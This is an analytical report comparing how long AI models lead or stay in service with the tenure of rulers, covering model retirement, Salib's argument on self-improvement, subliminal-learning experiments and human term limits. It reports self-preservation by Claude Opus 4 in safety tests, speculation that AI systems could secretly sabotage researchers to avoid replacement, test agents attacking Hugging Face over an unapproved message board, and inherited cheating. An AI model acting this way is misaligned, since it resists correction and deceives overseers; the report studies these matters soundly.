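The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of AI models' capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

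If the risk of losing the lead were the same every week, a median of seven weeks would mean a risk of about 9% a week, compared with about 8.3% a year for the average dictator. At 9% a week, a model would have less than a 1% chance of leading for a full year.

A leading AI model falls behind quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a leading model would trail by about that much a year later, which is more than the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Rivals can also catch up without secret techniques. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

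A model may stay in use after a more capable one appears, as GPT-4 did in ChatGPT for more than a year. A model's time in use is therefore a fairer comparison with a minister's career than its time in the lead.

| Career | Length |
|---|---|
| Sokollu Mehmed Pasha as grand vizier, 1565–1579 | 14 years |
| Average dictator | About 12 years |
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT, March 2023 to April 2025 | About 25 months |
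| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, May 2024 to February 2026, with a short gap | About 21 months |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, April to October 2026 (planned) | Under 6 months |

OpenAI has announced that it will withdraw GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex on 14 October 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* adds that developers can still use the model through the API, which lets other companies' software call it, so even GPT-5.5 will not stop working completely. Three models are also too few to show that service lives are getting shorter.

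The comparison with a vizier is closest if the developer is the sultan. A developer can retire a model at will, as a sultan could dismiss a vizier, but the developer also expects to have a better replacement within months. OpenAI keeps its customers when it replaces one model with another, just as a sultan kept his empire when he changed viziers. The 17 changes of lead are therefore evidence that models stay on top only briefly, not that the companies behind them are losing power.

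Obsolescence also differs from death because it depends on rivals. Alexander died at 32 although no one had surpassed him, whereas a model falls behind only while somebody is building better ones. If a dominant institution removed this competition by banning AI superior to its own, it could keep using its old models indefinitely. Caplan described a similar effect of rivals on totalitarian regimes, which he thought softened partly because freer countries existed for comparison.

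### How a weaker model might keep its power

An old AI model can have more power than a better one because people have come to depend on it. Similarly, a king may keep a minister who has run the tax office for thirty years, even if the minister's deputy is cleverer. The minister knows which governors cheat and which clerks can be trusted, so replacing him would be disruptive.

The withdrawal of GPT-5.5 gives an idea of what a change of model involves. Ordinary conversations will move automatically to a new default model. But according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026), people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account will have to change saved settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and any scripts that call GPT-5.5 by name. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) ("Farewell, GPT-5.5") warns that costs may also rise, because newer models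 tend to produce more text while working out an answer, and users pay for that text.

Fast progress can even discourage people from replacing an old model. Suppose a new model would save a firm $500,000 a year, but the firm would have to spend $300,000 to rewrite and test its purchasing system for it. If the firm expects to use the new model for two years, it gains $700,000 by switching. If it expects to change models again in six months, it saves only $250,000 and so loses $50,000 overall. It may then do better to keep the old model and wait for a larger improvement.

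The protection is weak when the developer can overrule its customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and after they complained, the company restored it to paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model again the following February, so users' attachment had kept it available for about six more months.

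An open-weight model is harder to withdraw, since its developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded. But a firm that can no longer manage without AI may still be able to swap one model for another. A particular model is secure only if its users depend on something a replacement can't easily supply. Even then, the model has power only in a limited sense unless it can use its position to achieve its aims. GPT-4o's users wanted to keep it, but nothing suggests that it achieved any aim of its own.

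### The successor problem

An AI system could try to escape obsolescence by building its own replacement, and the usual view is that it would. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, systems that can improve themselves "probably will", because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Foom, in which a system repeatedly builds better versions of itself, also depends on systems being willing to do this.

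The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. He starts from the standard case that advanced AI endangers humanity. A very capable system could have almost any goal, it would find money, power and its own survival useful for nearly all of them, and nobody knows how to ensure that its goal is the right one. Salib argues that an AI that builds a more capable AI would face the same danger. He describes AI systems as having fears and wishes, but says these words can be taken as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

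In his example, an AI system with the goal of making paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel. The stronger system then starts dismantling the computers that the first one runs on. Giving both systems the same goal might not prevent this. Developers usually reward a system in training for what it does itself, so its goal may become to maximise the paper clips that *it* makes. A successor with the same kind of goal would compete with it for metal.

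An AI system and its successor may develop different goals even if they are trained on the same reward. The first system might learn to value bending metal into clips, because bending earned rewards during its training. Its successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would then do better by the original reward, but the first system would see casting as a waste of metal.

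Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment that Salib describes, a system in a virtual world could open one locked chest with each key it found, and it earned rewards only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. The researchers then put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still gathered all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The experiment shows that two systems with the same rewards could end up with different goals, but it involved a simple system and doesn't show that a more advanced one would refuse to build a successor.

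Salib argues that whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. If it can align successors before it recognises the danger, it improves itself without a pause. If it recognises the danger first, it waits until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks the second case is much more likely, since most people can grasp the danger but very few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

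AI systems may not get to choose whether they improve themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier* agrees that an AI might become dangerous before it could build a stronger one that shared its values. But the commenter argues that if AI systems become good enough to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that in some ways this has already begun. Epoch AI's index has shown no plateau so far. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because people still decide which models to build and how to train them.

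Salib also considers what AI systems might do about this. The first few able to improve themselves could agree not to, perhaps by showing one another their code. They might also secretly sabotage human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. They would have an extra motive, because people tend to stop running obsolete models. An AI system that succeeded could stay in power without improving, like a ruler who removes talented subordinates before they can replace him.

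### Whether copying or alignment solves it

A system could make copies of itself instead of a better version. But Salib points out that exact copies would still be rivals if each wanted to make the paper clips itself. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a reason to expect less conflict. He proposes that an AI should value an outcome by the formula

S = Σ c × w,

where w is how well each person or system is doing and c, its connectedness, measures how much of the AI's own identity it carries. Identical copies carry the same identity, so the loss of one matters little. He compares it to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Copies would have more reason to resist deletion once they had gathered different memories. Both arguments are theoretical, and developers might well build systems that fit neither.

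Copying an AI system does not keep it from becoming obsolete, because a better model overtakes every copy at once. More copies can do more work, but the better model can be copied too. Salib considers faster hardware less risky for a system, since its goals could stay the same. But to gain much speed, the system might need to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice.

The old weights could also serve as insurance, since someone could delete a successor that turned out to have the wrong goals and restart the original. But Salib points out that a successor with changed goals would not want the original restored. The insurance works only if the successor can't reach the stored copy and someone else can restore it.

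Perfect alignment would be a solution. Salib says in a footnote that an AI might "accept replacement gladly" if its successor were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. In the simple model at the start of this report, *f* would then be 1, and it would hardly matter how briefly each AI served.

Small errors would compound quickly, though, because AI generations are short. If a new model came out every six months, there would be twenty handovers in ten years. If each handover preserved 95% of the previous model's aims, only about 36% of the original aims would remain. To keep 90% after ten years, each handover would have to preserve about 99.5%.

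Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could build systems only slightly more capable than the ones that test them, and have many fast testers check each new system's decisions. But a new system might behave well until it met a signal that no tester could produce. For example, the signal could be the two very large primes that multiply to give a particular number. Nobody may be able to work out those primes today, but a system could easily recognise them if someone found them years later. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest closely supervising a system whenever it meets something new, or inspecting its internal calculations, which would require far better tools than they knew of.

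A system might also accept an imperfect successor because it didn't regard it as a stranger. Under Hendrycks's formula, it would welcome an update that added skills and kept its memories, but resist one that erased them. Information counts for less the more systems share it. Suppose 80 of the 100 units of information that make up a system's identity are common skills, shared by a thousand systems, and 20 are memories and values that nobody else has. If the system shuts down and its successor has everything, the successor's connectedness is

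(80/1000 + 20) / 100 ≈ 0.20.

If it has only the common skills, the figure falls to 0.0008. But the formula treats all kinds of unique information alike. If the system's aims made up only one of the 20 units, a successor with quite different aims would still score 0.19. A system that reasoned this way might willingly hand its power to a successor that used that power for different aims.

Competition makes the problem harder, because a system that refused to build a successor until it had solved alignment would fall behind those that didn't wait. Even if most systems waited, those that didn't care about keeping their aims could improve first and overtake the cautious ones. The most powerful systems would then be those whose aims changed most readily, and power could keep growing for centuries without serving the same purpose for long.

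## What carries over when an AI model is reset or replaced

Salib's argument and Hendrycks's formula are about systems that nobody has built yet. But developers already reset and replace AI models regularly, and researchers have begun to measure how much carries over from one model to the next. A retired model's weights and notes may stay in storage. Its successor may train on text that it wrote, and its users may resist its retirement.

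### Stored weights

According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, the major developers take models out of service in nearly identical stages. At Anthropic, a model is "active" while the company fully supports it, "legacy" once updates stop, "deprecated" once it has a retirement date, and "retired" when requests to it fail. Developers may or may not keep a retired model's weights.

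On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

One of Anthropic's reasons comes from its safety tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful ones when the scenario offered no ethical option. This fits Salib's prediction that AI systems would resist successors with other goals, although invented scenarios are weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement is less final. It also cites users who prefer an old model, researchers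 who want to study one, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

Keeping a model's file costs little, but the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Most retired models therefore sit unused. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and that developers can ask for access. The company doesn't promise the same for other models, though its *Model deprecations* says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

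OpenAI has been less explicit, and did not mention the weights when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). It told customers in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the retired models remain available through the API. But Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that these did not include the version of GPT-4o that people had been using. OpenAI had updated the model several times under the same name. It removed the up-to-date version from the API on 17 February 2026, and the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

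In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after a model is retired. OpenAI may well keep them, since it would have good commercial and scientific reasons to, but these announcements contain no promise from OpenAI like Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

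The developer of an open-weight model doesn't make the decision alone. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having published the weights of their most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for other models.

Storing a model's weights preserves the model completely but passes nothing on to its successor. If Anthropic restarted the model after ten years, it would have all its old skills and dispositions, but its customers and permissions would long since have gone to other systems.

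Anthropic has a procedure through which an old model might influence later ones. Before storing a model, the company interviews it and records any preferences it expresses about how to develop and use future models. Anthropic doesn't commit to acting on these preferences. But after Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked in a trial interview for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model, Anthropic wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. The model's influence was very small, since the company had its own reasons to do both, and it depended on people choosing to act on the model's requests.

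### Notes and messages

Text is the easiest thing to pass from one AI system to another. Programming agents such as Claude Code read a file of instructions and notes about a project at the start of each session, and the user or the agent can add to that file. If a session grows too long for the model to process at once, the software has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and supplies them in later conversations.

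Such notes can survive a change of model as well as the end of a session. If a company replaces the model behind its programming agent, the new model can read the old one's file immediately, without further training, even if the two models are unrelated.

A summary may still leave out the reason for a decision. A note such as "don't use this supplier" might stem from a fraud, a late delivery or an instruction from a manager who has since left. The new model would probably follow the note anyway, so persistent memory can preserve an old system's decisions after the reasons for them are lost.

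Notes can also let a model build on its earlier work after retirement. Anthropic gave Opus 3 a newsletter because, in its retirement interview, the model expressed interest in continuing to share its thoughts. Staff review each essay and post it unedited. They plan to try showing the model its previous essays before it writes the next one. Its weights would stay the same, but each essay could depend on all the earlier ones.

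Instances sometimes leave information for one another even when their developer means to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, investigated one such case at OpenAI, where agents working on a cybersecurity test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agent that created the board was running short of computing time, so it handed its accumulated work to a new agent that had more time left.

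In that handover, the second instance could continue from where the first had stopped, so ending the first would not have erased its work. But the handover happened within a single test, so it isn't evidence that information survived a change of model. The investigators' account may also be incomplete, because they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence.

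### Training on an older model's text

Developers often train a new model, the student, to imitate an older or larger one, the teacher. This method is called distillation. The student picks up what the teacher's text contains. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that seem unrelated to the text, which they named "subliminal learning".

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

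1. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists and then asked it 50 questions, 100 times each. Their main student was a fairly small version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share rose to 50.4% in the most effective version of the standard set-up.

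Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which is roughly as follows. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change *d* to the teacher's weights gives it a trait. That change also slightly alters the teacher's answers to everything else, including requests for numbers. To a first approximation, its outputs change by *Jd*, where the matrix *J* contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight.

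The student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by

s = η JᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · d = η |Jd|²,

which can never be negative. If the teacher's outputs have changed at all, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even though it is only copying numbers. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so imitating the same numbers may push it in an unrelated direction. The argument covers small changes and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass.

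### Does the student need the same base model?

If this explanation is right, subliminal learning should work only when teacher and student come from the same base model, meaning the model as it was before anyone gave it the trait. As expected, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Several later experiments had similar results. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different developer. With OLMo as the teacher, the Qwen student named each animal less often than it had before training. Its rate for dogs, for example, fell from 10.1% to 5.2%. With Qwen as the teacher, OLMo's rates for cats and dogs rose by at most about one percentage point, and its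 rate for tigers fell.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They used many small models whose training histories were public, so they could vary one shared feature at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
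|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually faint. Tang and colleagues needed long training to get some of their strongest results between different models, and that training made the student models somewhat worse at handling language.

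The results differ when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In this kind of distillation, the student writes some text and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from another model had a stronger effect than one built from the student's own base.

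This method gives the student much more information. The text never mentions bears, but the teacher's probabilities include the chance of the word "bear" at every point. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in related tests, the effect shrank sharply. The result still matters in practice because developers increasingly train models this way, and a developer who checked only the text for unwanted traits would miss them.

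### Traits more serious than a love of owls

An inherited taste in animals gives no one any power, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether skills, hidden rules and a tendency to cheat could be passed on in the same way. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model to count the letters in a list of words and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student model trained on those answers became much better at counting letters. In another, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, yet partly learned the same rule. In a third, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by cheating, and its student was again trained only on numbers.

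| Behaviour | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French after a woman's name | 0% after a man's name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The student closed a little under half of the gap between its earlier score and the teacher's in the letter-counting test, and slightly more than half in the chess test. If every generation passed on half of a trait and nothing strengthened it again, only about 3% would remain after five handovers. None of the experiments went beyond a single handover, so how quickly a trait would fade over several generations is unknown.

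A shared base model mattered here too. When Dubiński and colleagues trained another developer's model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its score went from 9.8% to 9.5%. The same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task, so it was capable of learning the skill.

Some of the results also depended on giving the student the teacher's probabilities. With 90,000 lists of numbers and those probabilities, students learned the rule about French at the rate in the table. When the student got only the numbers, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists, and its best score was 17%. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but they don't claim that it happens when companies train models in the normal way, on larger and more varied data.

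Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect. They trained their student models with LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added numbers. Transfer was strongest when the size of this added set was intermediate, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model after training all its weights. The effect is therefore fragile, but it probably isn't specific to LoRA.

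The student may not acquire the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the student of an owl-loving teacher might name owls more often because the concept is more salient to it, without preferring them. Most experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students often pick up a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own.

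These doubts matter for the *share passed on*, which counts only power that still serves the old holder's aims. A successor that had become preoccupied with its predecessor's aim might not pursue it, and one that acquired a similar but different aim might work against the original. Subliminal learning is stronger evidence that developers can pass on unwanted traits by accident than that a model could pass its own aims to a successor. It is also more likely to matter for an update built on the same base model than for a new generation built on a different one, unless the developer trains the new model on the old one's output probabilities.

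### Users who want the old model back

User protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months after GPT-5 replaced it as the default model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within 24 hours OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw the model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

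Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence about the protesters than about ChatGPT's users in general.

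The protest achieved less for GPT-4o than it seemed to. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This meant that some of the people most attached to GPT-4o were sometimes talking to its replacement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

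The second protest was larger than the first. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and the daily number peaked around the February retirement. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity, because the restored version was open only to subscribers. But the figure also suggests that OpenAI risked little business by refusing.

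OpenAI had another reason to expect less trouble. It said complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users choose a warmer style. These models thus inherited some of GPT-4o's manner because users asked for it, though OpenAI decided what to keep.

Many users didn't accept the successors as equal. Among the 22,879 posts in Wu's collection that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off.

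Users' loyalty to GPT-4o helped keep it in service but would not have helped a successor. Oliver Cromwell's officers obeyed him and then turned on his son, and many of GPT-4o's admirers likewise rejected GPT-5. The more people's attachment depends on one model's particular character, the less of it carries over to the next model. A company's dependence on whichever model runs its purchasing system would carry over much more easily.

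*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. This can happen without the model intending it. If users reward warmth, developers will train for it, and people will defend the resulting model when it is due to be retired.

### No known case of power growing from model to model

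There is no known evidence that an AI model has built up power across generations. Each model would have to pass on more power than it received, and its successor would have to use that power for the same aims. The training experiments measure how much of a single trait passes to the student model, not whether the student gains money, permissions or people who depend on it. A student that gets better at counting letters, for example, doesn't gain any of these as a result.

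In the real cases, different parts of a system's power ended up with different holders. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, but GPT-4o's supporters stayed loyal to the older model. The agent that created the message board passed on its work, but there is no evidence beyond that test. Opus 3 still has readers, and Anthropic decides whether they have access to it.

Long-running agents might combine these kinds of carryover. If a company's purchasing agent kept its notes, passwords and suppliers through five changes of model, and each new model was trained on the previous one's decisions, much more could carry over than in any of the cases so far. The company could check for this by recording what the agent was allowed to spend and decide before and after each change, and whether successive models pursued the same goals.

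## How human institutions have limited tenure by rule

Societies have long made powerful people leave office on a fixed date or at a fixed age instead of waiting for them to die. Some of these limits held for centuries, while others lasted only until someone powerful enough wanted to break them. Lawmakers also had to deal with institutions that can own property indefinitely, such as monasteries and companies.

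### One year as consul

According to tradition, the Romans drove out their last king around 509 BC and gave his powers to two consuls elected for one-year terms. In an emergency, a consul could appoint a dictator, who outranked the other magistrates while he carried out a particular task, such as fighting a war, holding an election, or hammering a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off plague. Custom required him to resign as soon as he finished.

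According to many accounts, a Roman dictator could serve for at most six months. Recorded practice doesn't always fit this, and the historian Livy has one dictator object to such a limit as unorthodox. Still, most recorded dictators gave up their powers quickly. Staying on would have been difficult because the consuls and tribunes remained in office alongside them, the Senate controlled the treasury, and the soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign.

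The Romans weakened the consuls' one-year limit because it wasted experience. In 327 BC, Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging a city near modern Naples when his year ran out, and the Romans let him keep his command. Such extensions were routine by 241 BC. They helped Rome win long wars abroad, but its generals no longer had to hand over their armies after a year. By the first century BC, many soldiers had no farm to return to and relied on their general to get them land.

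In 82 BC, the general Sulla won a civil war and had an assembly make him dictator with no end date. He gave up the post within about three years, but Julius Caesar, who later held it, did not intend to. Caesar had commanded in Gaul for most of a decade when the Senate ordered him to give up his army, and in January 49 BC he led it into Italy instead. He became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and dictator for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators, who had no peaceful way left to end his term, stabbed him to death within seven weeks.

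In the republic of Florence, the nine men who formed the government served for only two months at a time, and officials drew their names by lot from bags. Yet Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, dominated the city for thirty years from 1434 while seldom holding office. His allies sat on the committee that decided whose names went into the bags. Most of his accumulated power consisted of money and loyal followers, which term limits did not restrict.

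### Moving officials and retiring them

Imperial China rotated its officials to stop them from building a local following. Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1912, a magistrate could not serve in his home province and usually moved on within a few years. When he arrived he didn't know the district, and often couldn't understand its dialect, so he depended on clerks who had worked there for decades. Some of the power that rotation took from magistrates therefore went to their clerks. The emperor was still better off, because clerks could take bribes but were very unlikely to raise an army.

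After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping tried to stop Chinese leaders from ruling until they died. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and the Communist Party began to retire its veterans. By the early 2000s, the party followed an unwritten norm that members of its highest bodies could serve another term only if they were 67 or younger at the party congress.

Term limits can help a dictatorship last, even though they shorten its leaders' careers. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, explain that ambitious politicians have less reason to plot a coup if they expect a turn as leader.

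Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao gave up the leadership of China's Communist Party in 2002 and 2012, when each had powerful colleagues and retired elders around him. Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, removed many potential opponents through an anti-corruption campaign. In March 2018, the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

The presidency is the least important of Xi's three main posts. He also leads the party and the armed forces, and neither of those posts had a formal term limit. Deng had never been president. In 1992, when he was 87 and held no office, he toured southern China to revive his market reforms, and the party followed his lead.

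The age norm broke down soon after the term limit. At the 2022 party congress, Xi stayed on at 69 and one of his generals, Zhang Youxia, stayed on at 72, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the leadership at 67. If a leader can exempt his allies from an age limit and retire other people early, the limit increases his power instead of checking it.

### How presidents overstay

Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 cases since 2000, in 106 countries, where a president's last permitted term was due to end. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of that term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution, and most had first come to power through a democratic election.

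| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by a court | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and control him | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and start counting again | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Two thirds of the attempts to overstay succeeded, but that rate understates how well the limits worked. Versteeg and colleagues counted an attempt only if the president took real steps towards staying, so the rate leaves out presidents whom the limits deterred from trying. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to overstay but never tried, because he knew he would fail.

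When attempts to get around term limits failed, popular resistance was usually the reason. Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when he tried to amend the constitution in 2014. Protesters set fire to the parliament building, and he fled the country. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba had a bill ready in 2001 but dropped it the day before it was due in parliament because he saw he might lose.

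Courts were much less effective. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that had halted an attempt to stay in office. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay. Bolivian voters refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run again, but the next year the constitutional court ruled that he could. He lost power in 2019 after a disputed election, mass protests and the loss of the army's support.

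Controlling a successor is difficult because whoever holds the office can use its powers against the person who arranged the appointment. Plutarco Elías Calles dominated the next three Mexican presidents after his term ended in 1928, but the fourth, Lázaro Cárdenas, deported him to the United States in 1936. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, to succeed him in 2017. Within a year, Moreno had held a referendum that restored term limits and blocked Correa's return.

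In 2008, Russia's constitution barred a president only from serving more than two terms in a row, so Vladimir Putin became prime minister, left the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, and took it back in 2012. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, defend limits of this kind, arguing that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that allows them to return later, and that other politicians can gain strength while they are away. In Russia, other politicians gained very little strength, and in 2020 Putin had the constitution changed so that his earlier terms no longer counted toward the limit.

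### Does abolishing the limit keep a leader in power?

A president who removes a term limit may stay in office for decades, but he might have lasted a long time anyway. In *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021) studied 3,409 national leaders from 1875 to 2015. Leaders who removed term limits lasted about ten years on average, compared with about two years for those who changed the constitution without removing them.

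Maboudi and colleagues then fitted a Cox model, the method Sandberg used to estimate the effect of ageing. After they controlled for factors such as regime type, economic growth and conflict, leaders who had removed the limit had a *hazard*, or risk of leaving office at any given time, more than 40% lower. Their summary describes this as a stay in office more than 40% longer, but if a leader's risk is the same every year, cutting it by 40% makes his average stay about 67% longer (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67).

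Either figure may exaggerate the effect, because a leader has to survive in office long enough to change the constitution. If every leader faced a constant 10% annual risk of leaving office, and everyone who lasted five years then abolished the limit without changing their risk, those who abolished it would serve 15 years on average and the others about 2.3. So the large gap in the raw averages could arise even if removing limits had no effect.

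The Cox model doesn't fully solve this problem. It gives each leader one value for his whole career, so someone who abolished the limit in his eighth year counts as having done so from the start. Strong leaders may also find it easier to change the constitution and to stay in power. Maboudi and colleagues tried to account for strength, but they judged how strong a leader had been by how his career ended, classing him as weak if he eventually lost power through a coup, civil war or assassination.

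The presidents who tried to overstay and failed are a fairer comparison, because they too had survived to the end of their terms and wanted to stay. They were probably weaker than those who succeeded, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. Still, it shows that a term limit can remove a president who is healthy, ambitious and in control of the government.

### Somebody else has to enforce the exit

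A limit on tenure works only if someone other than the office-holder can make him leave. Early Roman dictators depended on magistrates and soldiers who would not have supported them after their task was done, whereas Caesar's army depended on him. Chinese emperors could transfer magistrates to other provinces, but nobody could remove Xi Jinping from office.

The enforcers also have to agree that a leader's term is over. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, find that leaders of established democracies nearly always obey term limits, and argue that the clarity of the rule probably makes it easier to enforce. People can disagree about whether a president has abused his powers, but they can easily tell whether he has exceeded a two-term limit. A crowd is more likely to form if each person knows that everyone else has noticed the same breach.

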